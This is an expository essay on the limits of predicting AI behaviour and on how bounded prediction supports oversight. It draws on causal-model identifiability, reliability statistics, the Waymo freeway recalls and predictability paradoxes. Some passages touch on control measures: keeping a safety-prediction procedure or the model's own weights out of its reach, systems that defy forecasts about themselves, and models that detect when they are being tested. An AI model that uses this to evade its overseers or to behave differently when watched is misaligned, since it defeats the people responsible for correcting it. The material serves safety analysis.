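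Many internal models may fit what the observer has seen. The observer can rule out a decision d* in the new situation only if, in every one of these models, some other decision d has a higher expected utility. The difference in expected utility between d and d* is the preference gap. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two are equivalent when the agent has only two decisions to choose from. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the decisions ruled out are the dangerous ones.

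Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for a fixed variable. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are decisions d and d* for which L(d) > U(d*), where

L(d) = (m × s) / (s + u)

U(d*) = (m* × s* + u*) / (s* + u*)

The plain letters describe the training cases in which the agent chose d, and the starred letters those in which it chose d*:

- s is the share of these cases in which Z already had the value z and the agent had the same information c that it has now. Fixing Z changes nothing in them, so the observer knows how they turn out.
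- m is the average utility in the cases that s counts.
- u is the share in which Z had some other value. The observer has never seen what happens to these cases when Z is z.

The remaining cases, in which Z was z but the agent had other information, don't matter because fixing Z leaves them as they were. L(d) is the lowest expected utility that d could have, given the data. It is calculated as if all the unseen cases had information c and a utility of 0, so they add to the denominator but not the numerator. U(d*) is the highest expected utility that d* could have, with a utility of 1 in every unseen case. The observer can rule out d* only when L(d) is greater than U(d*).

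This is a demanding test. Suppose that the outcome is simply success or failure and that the agent has no extra information about each case. The smallest possible preference gap is then

P_d(z, success) + P_d*(z, failure) − 1,

where the first term is the share of cases with decision d in which Z was z and d succeeded, and the second is the share of cases with d* in which Z was z and d* failed. Neither can be larger than the share of training cases in which Z was z. If that share doesn't depend on the decision, it must be more than half before the observer can rule anything out. For example, if Z was z in 90 per cent of cases, d succeeded in all of those and d* failed in two thirds of them, the gap is at least 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, and the observer can exclude d*. If Z was z in only 40 per cent of cases, no results could be good enough.

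### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can tell them apart. A blood-pressure variable Z is 1 for types 1 and 4, and 0 for the others. The developers then consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. The table shows which types recover (1) and which don't (0) in training, followed by the results with the second drug according to two possible internal models.

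| Type | Z in training | A, training | B, training | A, model 1 | B, model 1 | A, model 2 | B, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly and agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. They disagree about the other three types, which nobody has seen with Z at 1. According to model 1, 20 per cent of patients on the second drug recover with A and 80 per cent with B, so an AI with that model chooses B. According to model 2, 80 per cent recover with A and 40 per cent with B, so an AI with that model chooses A. The observer can't tell which model the AI has.

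The formula for the smallest gap confirms that being cleverer wouldn't help. In training, 40 per cent of all patients had Z at 1 and recovered with B, and 20 per cent had Z at 1 and failed to recover with A. B's advantage over A could therefore be as low as 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which is what model 2 gives. A's advantage over B could be as low as 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. This is worse for A than model 1 and comes from a third model, in which B cures everyone and A cures only type 4. Both figures are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Without any data both figures would be −1, so the data do exclude some models.

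### Vaguer changes and weaker assumptions

The observer can predict less when nobody knows exactly what has changed. Suppose the AI learns only that something about blood pressure works differently at a new hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that both limits then fall to −1 whatever the training data were, so past behaviour gives no information about what the AI will prefer. Some knowledge of the new setting helps a little. If the new patients are older and 90 per cent of them have Z at 1, B's advantage among patients with Z at 1 can't be below −0.55, but A's could still be −1.

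They also allow for an agent whose model of the training setting is slightly wrong, or one that has learned to pursue something that only resembles recovery. The table lists the limits for the medical AI.

| Situation | Lower limit on B's advantage | Lower limit on A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, Z fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
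| Agent counts a recovery as a success at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% with Z at 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unspecified change to Z | −1 | −1 |

An agent may also fail to notice small differences between its options. The observer can then exclude a decision only when the gap exceeds some threshold λ, rather than zero. The method still works with these changes, but each one makes useful exclusions harder to reach. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the measured one, the limits return to −1.

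The limits tighten if the agent is also grounded in settings where experimenters have fixed some of the variables, or if the observer knows something about which variables affect which. But Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can never settle some questions, such as whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair, in the sense that it would expect the same result for someone of another race or gender.

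How much this matters for real systems depends on whether they have causal models. In a summary of the work, Bellot and colleagues cite results showing that agents must learn such a model if they can adapt to a large enough range of changes. The theorems also allow for every model that fits the data, however contrived. Real agents probably learn some models much more readily than others. An observer who knew which models these were could predict more, but would be relying on knowledge of how agents learn as well as on their behaviour.

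### What a forecast of results requires

These theorems concern decisions, which Yudkowsky never claimed to predict. A defender of his view could still predict that the AI will pick whichever treatment works, but only if the AI's model is still right after the change. Suppose model 1 describes the real patients and the AI has model 2. It will choose A, and 20 per cent of patients will recover when 80 per cent could have. The forecast of a good result is wrong even though the AI wants patients to recover, chooses perfectly according to its model and made no errors about its training setting. Similarly, a friend who drives well and wants to reach the airport may not get there if they learned the streets of a different city.

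This problem is easy to miss in chess because the rules never change. Deep Blue's knowledge of how the pieces move was as accurate against Kasparov as in any earlier game. Another system might learn its goal and its model of the world from data, then work in new surroundings. To predict its results with similar confidence, people first have to establish what its goal is and whether its model is accurate in those surroundings.

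People can be confident that a capable agent will achieve at least its goal and still be very uncertain about what else it will do on the way. A passenger can predict that a friend will drive them somewhere on time without predicting whether the friend will run a red light. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that in rich domains, whose rules people don't fully know, an agent may find solutions that people wouldn't recognise even if someone described them in advance. Its example is a person in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for an air conditioner. In such domains, people may be unable to put a low upper limit on how well the agent could do.

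The view refutes the claim that nobody can know anything useful about a smarter agent. It replaces the hopeless task of foreseeing every action with questions about the agent's aims, competence and picture of the world. Behaviour in training only partly reveals these. The limits that Bellot and colleagues prove apply to an observer who has only behaviour to go on, so they take their results as a reason to design agents' world models deliberately or find ways to infer them.

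## The case that bounded prediction is enough for oversight

Engineers can't predict exactly what an airliner, a telephone network or a nuclear power station will do over its lifetime, so they set limits on how often it may fail and how much harm a failure may do, then look for evidence that it will stay within them. People who take this view of AI accept that they can't foresee every action and may never fully know a system's aims, but they argue that oversight needs neither as long as the limits are sound. Complex software has met strict limits before. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept their downtime below three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990.

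### Predictable in what respect, for whom and for how long

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity indicator" for any measurable result that people care about in an AI system, such as safety, accuracy or response time. An indicator can be predictable even when the system's output is not. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may hope for wording they couldn't have predicted, but still want to know beforehand that the speech will contain nothing offensive.

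On this account a system is never simply predictable or unpredictable. In the simplest version of the definition, its unpredictability is

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

Here i is the task, s the system, u the user, and V the indicator, whose actual value is v. The predictor p̂ assigns a probability to each possible value of V, S measures how far those probabilities were from v, and E averages over the tasks and users the system will encounter. The minimum is over all predictors that someone could build within a given budget. A fuller version adds a time horizon, because predicting whether a chatbot's next answer will be safe is different from predicting whether its user will come to depend on it.

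Q quantifies the difference between self-driving cars that complete the same 62.5 per cent of their journeys. Suppose one car always fails in fog and never otherwise, while another fails at random. If S is the squared error, a forecaster who knows the weather can predict the fog-sensitive car with no error. For the random car, the best possible forecast is 62.5 per cent every time, which gives an average error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23.

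The validity envelope is the largest set of cases in which the average result is at least ω and the forecasting error is at most σ. It needs both thresholds because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, and so has a low Q. Operators can refuse any case outside the envelope and still make good use of a system that is unreliable there.

The predictor may be a person, the system itself or a separate model trained on past results. The predictor can assess a case before the system runs, or assess the output before anyone uses it. Assessing the output is easier, but it doesn't help if running the system is already dangerous, which was Yampolskiy's worry about testing a superintelligence. With either method, the envelope is reliable only to the extent that new cases resemble past ones.

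### What control and oversight require

An envelope protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. Manheim and Homewood argue that control without human supervision requires a formal description of the system and of every situation in which the limits must hold, along with enough feedback to correct errors. Engineers have this for simple machinery. For more complicated equipment, they combine fixed limits with human monitoring. Automatic flight guidance may run only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather, infusion pumps have permitted dose ranges, and industrial robots work inside safety cages. The cage supports the engineering view especially well because it protects people outside it without anyone predicting how the robot's arm will move.

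Monitoring is less dependable than a cage because people get used to alarms and ignore them, or misunderstand one another. A person whose only job is to approve a machine's decisions may provide only the appearance of oversight. Real oversight requires supervisors who understand the system well enough to recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood think this rules out real-time oversight of language models that change the code of complex programs, since even the programs' developers often can't tell what a change will affect. Automated tests can still check such changes. Oversight can also lapse when the use of a system changes. For example, a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain loses that safeguard when it carries only children.

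Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure of oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that oversight covers 95 per cent of a system's failures, detects 90 per cent of those it covers and repairs 90 per cent of those it detects. It then corrects about 77 per cent of all failures. Nearly a quarter remain uncorrected even though each stage has a success rate of at least 90 per cent, so it still matters how often the system fails.

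### The rule of three

The simplest way to put a limit on a failure rate is to test the system many times and see no failures. Suppose that it fails with an unknown probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

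(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The limit is about 3 per cent after 100 trials without a failure, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single failure during the test raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Testers must also recognise every failure, which is harder with a language model's answers than with illegal chess moves.

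For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation replace trials. The best-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft 342 years. Such a strict target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system which just meets it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

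### Why testing alone can't support the aviation target

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they test one copy, and 114 years if they test 10,000 copies, though they can rarely afford more than ten.

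Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. An observer who initially knows nothing about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the system an even chance of running another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify an even chance of a thousand more. To justify an even chance of a million hours after the same test, the observer must practically have believed beforehand that the system would run that long.

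Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less over time, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, a twelvefold increase in total testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

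Butler and Finelli also examined a way to build reliable software from less reliable parts. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have.

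Testing can't show that software versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. In Butler and Finelli's example, engineers who then assumed independence would think the system was more than 300 times safer than it was. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the reliability requirement or giving up on establishing it by experiment, and found neither appealing.

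### What aviation uses besides tests

The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini discussed sets out good practice for developing and documenting programs, but gives no numerical failure rate for them. They objected that following good practice falls far short of showing that the software is safe enough. A later edition, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, still does not rely on methods for predicting software reliability because they did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

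Engineers also choose designs that are easier to assess. They keep critical functions in small, separate units so that a fault in one doesn't spread, and they add safety monitors that are as independent as possible of the main system. They change trusted designs a little at a time. They can also prove some properties mathematically, for example that an output appears only when two parts of a program agree. But a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

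Another approach is to rely less on the software. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, as Littlewood and Strigini described it, designers could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protective equipment.

Even combined, these methods left a gap, often of several orders of magnitude, between the dependability engineers could show and what some applications required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that the gap remained two decades after their original paper. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more hours of operation, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked its results.

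Scheduled air travel has nevertheless become remarkably safe. Part of the reason that people can be confident of this is experience in service, which does something that analysis before the first flight can't. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an illustration. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified aircraft types crash at most once in ten million flights, as their makers claim, but that the analysis was wrong for the other 10 per cent, which crash once in a hundred flights. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about

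0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

per flight. Almost all of this comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so making the claimed rate even lower would hardly help.

A bad type would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash. After 1,000 safe flights, a passenger can therefore be nearly certain that the type is a good one, and the risk per flight falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. But somebody has to take those first flights, and there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that one of them will crash. Strigini proposes adding a second, more modest argument that holds even if the main one fails. If engineers could show that a bad type would crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the initial risk per flight would be about 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³.

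### Waymo's average and the closed lanes

Driverless taxis have begun to build a similar record. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own figures, they had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Researchers at an institute funded by American car insurers found an 81 per cent reduction in crashes with injuries over an earlier 50 million miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

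These averages support a useful forecast. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles between April and June. At the same rates, they should have about 34 crashes with injuries over another 50 million miles on similar streets, while human drivers would have nearly 190.

The record supports much weaker conclusions about deaths, because Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Strigini gives an example of a very strict requirement, that an automated car should cause no more than one death in ten billion miles. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 billion miles without a death, or about 150 years at Waymo's spring 2026 pace.

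The averages also gave no information about how the cars would handle roadworks on freeways. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its staff pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Identifying the hazard didn't show how often the cars would mishandle it.

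In April and May 2026, several Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to change their software, and resumed the rides in July. But from 1 October, 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of them drove into the same construction zone near San Francisco on 5 November, and the next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then tightened its conditions for freeway driving, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

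Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide. It was still working on a remedy when it filed a new recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

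The safety record and the ban are consistent. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes on surface streets, not freeways. Its closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have changed the crash rate wherever they had happened. In the terms of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the average forecast one indicator well in one set of conditions, while the ban concerned a different indicator in different conditions. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, had criticised such summaries on these grounds before the ban. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), he argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

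The incidents also show why a fleet's miles may be weaker evidence than their number suggests. Waymo's cars share their software, so a construction zone that confuses one car may confuse the next, as apparently happened on 5 November. Most freeway miles also contain no roadworks, so they provide no evidence of how the cars handle roadworks. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures of many different kinds, without a car entering a closed lane, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a repaired car enters fewer than one closed lane in a thousand.

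A defender of bounded prediction can fairly reply that oversight eventually worked. People noticed the failures, and the regulator barred the cars from freeways, while service continued on city streets, where the evidence is good. But this took about six months and two failed corrections, and road workers were at risk in the meantime.

### Which failure rates are tolerable

How low a failure rate must be depends on how often people use the system and how much each failure costs. If a system performs N tasks a year, fails with probability p and causes a loss L each time, its expected yearly loss is N × p × L. Someone who is willing to accept an expected loss of B a year can therefore tolerate a failure rate of up to

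p = B / (N × L)

The numbers in this example are invented. A service performs 10 million tasks a year, and its operator accepts an expected loss of $1 million a year, or 10 cents a task. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Failure | Loss per failure | Highest tolerable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that someone has to redo | $10 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| A payment to the wrong account | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
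| A factory fire | $10 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| A long regional blackout | $10 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

Testing is enough for the first failure and probably for the second. The trials would equal 30 years of normal use for the factory fire and 30,000 years for the blackout. If the service grew tenfold and the operator accepted no more loss than before, every tolerable rate would fall to a tenth and every test would have to be ten times as long. How much loss to accept is not a technical question, and Littlewood and Strigini describe setting a less strict requirement as a social and political choice about risk.

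If oversight corrected 77 per cent of failures before they did any damage, as in the earlier example, the service could tolerate about four times as many failures. Limiting the damage from each failure can raise the tolerable rate further. If the bank refuses any payment above $100, a mistaken payment costs at most $100 instead of $10,000, so the tolerable rate rises to 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials without a failure are enough. Nobody has to predict which payments the system will attempt, as long as it can't raise the limit or split a large payment into many small ones.

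The calculation treats one enormous loss as equivalent to many small ones with the same total. This makes sense for an insurer that can pay for the blackout and carry on, but not for the catastrophes that concern Yampolskiy, which people can't reverse or survive. The calculation also requires an estimate of the worst loss that a failure could cause. Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about control and oversight for limited, well-understood systems, but warn against relying on either for future autonomous systems whose risks nobody has yet identified. No one can estimate L for such systems, so even a very low measured failure rate doesn't bound the expected loss.

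## Whether a system can defy any prediction made about it

Tests leave gaps because people can't try everything a system might meet, but according to an older philosophical argument, some forecasts would fail even if the forecaster knew everything. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every item in the universe. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the world's state at one time fix everything that follows, so this intellect could calculate the whole future.

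Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that seems to pose a problem for Laplace's intellect. The box flashes red if someone enters the forecast "green", and green if someone enters "red", like the program that goes right when the forecast is "left". If the intellect has to enter its forecast, the forecast will be wrong, however much the intellect knows and however long it calculates.

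Yampolskiy's proof depends on the system being smarter than its predictor. The box has no intelligence at all, so it raises a separate problem.

### From Popper to Scriven

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor inside the world could fully predict itself. As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, he relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic, and whose rules a computer can follow, contains statements that the system can neither prove nor refute. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find a gap in Popper's reasoning. His example is a machine that can't foresee whether it will later manage to answer a certain mathematical question about its own consistency. But a machine that answered every mathematical question with an error message could easily foresee its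 answers.

The brain researcher Donald MacKay credited Popper with the basic idea but used a simpler example. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines an observer who knows every detail of someone's brain and writes down whether they will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. Once the person reads the note, their brain is no longer in the state that the observer used. The observer could adjust the prediction for this change, but would then have to account for the effects of the adjustment, and so on without end. MacKay accepted that an observer who kept the prediction secret could forecast the choice accurately, provided the brain is deterministic.

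Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a prediction can be defied even if it is kept secret. His chooser wants to prove the predictor wrong, knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out what follows from it. The chooser can therefore calculate the prediction and do something else. The chooser must value surprising the predictor more than the difference in value between the best and worst options. For example, someone who values a surprise at $7 would give up a $10 option for an unpredicted $4 one.

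Vaguer forecasts can still be correct when a system defies precise ones. A chooser with 100 options can defy 99 predictors at once, but not 100 who between them name every option. A system also cannot defy a forecast by doing something it is unable to do, so limits it has no means of breaking still hold. Ismael's box can falsify any forecast of its colour that someone enters, but not the forecast that it will flash red or green. A robot in a safety cage could defy every forecast about how its arm will move without ever reaching the people outside.

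### The contest between predictor and chooser

Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. To predict the chooser, the predictor must work through the chooser's calculation, which includes working through the predictor's, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the forecast, and it comes true. If only the chooser finishes, the predictor has to guess.

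For any given predictor, some possible chooser can escape it, but no chooser can escape every possible predictor. When the prediction is kept secret, success depends on who has more resources, which puts people at a disadvantage against a system that out-calculates them. But Scriven's chooser also needs all of the predictor's information, and people may be able to withhold some of it.

Rummens and Cuypers remove the contest. In their version, the predictor must print its forecast at a fixed time before the choice, and the chooser reads it. Let P be the printed forecast and A the action, each either 0 or 1. In a deterministic world, the initial state U₀ fixes both:

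P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

A correct forecast also requires the forecast P to equal the action A. That makes three equations for two unknowns, which may have no solution. If the chooser always does the opposite of what it reads, there is none, because P would have to equal not-P. An observer outside the universe avoids the problem because its forecast is a third unknown that affects nothing.

The predictor may even be able to compute what the chooser will do. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. The chooser will then pick 1, and the predictor can work this out, but printing 1 would make the chooser pick 0. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) describes such a predictor as having a correct answer that it can't reveal without making it wrong.

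Acting on a forecast can also reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer expects an applicant to have another accident and refuses to cover him. The applicant infers the forecast, drives more carefully and proves it wrong. Tightening the restrictions on an AI system because of a forecast may give it a similar clue, and some models already detect when someone is testing them. For oversight, though, a forecast doesn't have to come true to be useful, because it can lead someone to prevent the accident it predicts.

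### Why an insider can't be Laplace's intellect

Philosophers disagree about what the box shows. Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe could know enough to be Laplace's intellect. The laws fix a future event only given the total state of the world, and a predictor inside the universe could collect facts forever without ruling out something else that might interfere. According to relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some of the influences on tomorrow's events can't have reached anyone here yet.

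This may rule out a perfect prediction of everything, but it doesn't seem to be why forecasts about the box fail. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst makes a similar objection to explanations based on imprecise measurement. Someone could build the box to tolerate small errors and run it soon enough that the predictor's knowledge is adequate, and the revealed forecast would still be wrong.

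The philosopher Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács defends, traces the paradox to logic. He argues that it arises even if nobody reveals the forecast, provided the chooser can run the predictor's algorithm, and that the contradiction is the one Alan Turing used to prove the halting problem undecidable. Rummens replies that in some versions of the paradox nothing is undecidable. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. That is right about prediction from outside the system, but a predictor whose forecasts reach the system still faces the unsolvable equation.

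The physicist David Wolpert proved a related theorem in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). The theorem doesn't assume that anything is trying to defy a prediction, and it holds whatever the laws of physics are. Wolpert's inference device has a setup, which includes the question and any starting data, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

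Wolpert proved that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if people can set them up independently. If they could, the first device could be set up to correctly answer "Is the other's conclusion yes?", so its conclusion would always match the second's. The second could be set up to correctly answer "Is the other's conclusion no?", so its conclusion would always be the opposite of the first's. With both setups in place, the two conclusions would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

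The theorem allows one device to predict the other perfectly, and doesn't specify a rate at which the other must fail. A perfect predictor of an AI system, in Wolpert's sense, must therefore be one that the system can't perfectly predict in return.

### Announced forecasts that come true

The box reverses its behaviour completely when the forecast changes, but many responses are more gradual. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that in such cases a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Their main condition is that the response is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes behaviour jump.

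Imagine a traffic service that announces what share p of drivers will take a certain bridge. The higher the announced share, the more drivers avoid the bridge, and the share who actually take it is

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

If the service announces 90 per cent, only 45 per cent take the bridge. To be right, it needs p = R(p), which gives 1.5p = 0.9 and p = 0.6. If it announces 60 per cent, 60 per cent take the bridge. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

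This also weakens MacKay's argument. If the service starts at 0.9 and keeps revising its forecast to allow for the effect of the last one, it gets 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625, 0.61875 and so on. The regress never ends, but the forecasts converge on 0.6, with each error half the size of the one before. The service can also find 0.6 directly by solving the equation.

Every continuous response of this kind has at least one fixed point. A share lies between 0 and 1, so R(p) can't be below p when p is 0, or above p when p is 1. Because R is continuous, R(p) must equal p somewhere from 0 to 1. A response with a step may have no fixed point. If 90 per cent of drivers take the bridge when the announced share is below half, and 30 per cent take it otherwise, no announcement is correct. Ismael's box is an extreme case of a step.

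Scriven overlooked this possibility when he claimed that a contrary chooser can falsify statistical forecasts just as easily as forecasts of single choices. His chooser hears that they will pick from the first half of the options r per cent of the time, and does so (100 − r) per cent of the time. But a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct, because the two percentages are then equal. To defeat every such forecast, the chooser's actual percentage must jump at some point as the forecast varies from 0 to 100.

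Machine-learning researchers study the same effect under the name "performative prediction". For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that a model repeatedly retrained on the data its predictions influence will converge if that influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

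A correct public forecast can be unwelcome. "This bank will fail" and "This bank will survive" might each come true if enough depositors believed it, so whoever makes the announcement partly chooses the outcome. To find a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after it is announced, forecasters also need to know how the audience would respond to each possible forecast. If the audience is an AI system reading forecasts about itself, they might have to learn this from the behaviour they were trying to predict.

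### Systems that predict themselves

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the idea of self-prediction to AI. They suppose that someone has a fairly simple procedure for predicting with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely, and argue that this is impossible:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out which way they point.
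2. A sufficiently intelligent system could run any procedure simpler than itself. It could therefore use the safety procedure to learn the results of its deliberation about safe and unsafe actions in advance.
3. So there is no such procedure.

The first premise rests on intuition. It is consistent with an outsider predicting a person's choice of dinner from the state of their brain, because the prediction would take far more calculation than the choice itself and so would give the person no shortcut.

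Even if a system cannot predict the result of its deliberation, it may be able to predict some properties of that result. A chess engine could report, before it starts searching, that its move will be legal. A system might similarly be able to establish that it will stay within some safe limit whatever it decides, if something other than its deliberation enforces the limit.

The second premise fails if the system can't apply the procedure to itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this reply ad hoc because they don't know how to build a flexible learner that can't do this. People could instead try to keep the procedure, or the system's own weights, out of its reach. This would be a security problem, and a hard one if the system is very capable, but it isn't logically impossible. The procedure might also be more complex than the system, although Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that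 such a procedure would itself be intelligent enough to need predicting.

They base their concession about probabilistic predictions on the everyday experience of being fairly sure, without deliberating, that one won't have ice cream for dinner. In a follow-up post, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn says the argument is based on intuition and isn't essential to their main point.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent whose reasoning is consistent and computable can calculate its own prediction horizon for every deterministic environment in which small errors grow exponentially. The prediction horizon is the longest time for which the agent's forecasts stay within a chosen error from every possible starting state. To confirm a proposed horizon, the agent would have to show that its error stays within that limit for every starting state, a task Ganguly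 links to the halting problem and to Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The proof is a sketch and includes no constructed example of its central claim, that at least one agent must face a true statement about its own accuracy that it can't prove. Even if the result holds, an agent that can't find its longest reliable horizon in every environment may still be able to establish a shorter one in a particular environment. Outsiders can also measure an agent's accuracy, as weather forecasters learn how good their three-day forecasts are by comparing thousands of them with the weather that followed. Ganguly, too, sees the limits on self-verification as a reason to use probabilistic or external checks.

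## What undecidability theorems say about verifying AI

Theorems like Alan Turing's on the halting problem rule out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but they still allow a proof that a particular program is safe. They therefore don't establish that nobody can verify a superintelligence, as some researchers conclude from Turing's theorem. For a real AI system, the larger obstacles are the time it could take to find a safety proof and the accuracy of the description of the world on which the proof depends.

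### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Simply running the program gives only half an answer. If it stops, the answer is clear, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure gives the full answer for every program. His proof supposes that someone has written a checker that is always right, and uses it to build a program that it gets wrong:

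1. The checker reads the text of any program, together with an input, and reports either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. A new program, Contrary, reads the text of a program and asks the checker what that program would do with its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite: it runs forever if the report is "stops", and stops if the report is "runs forever".
3. Someone gives Contrary its own text. If the checker reports "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the checker reports "runs forever", Contrary stops.
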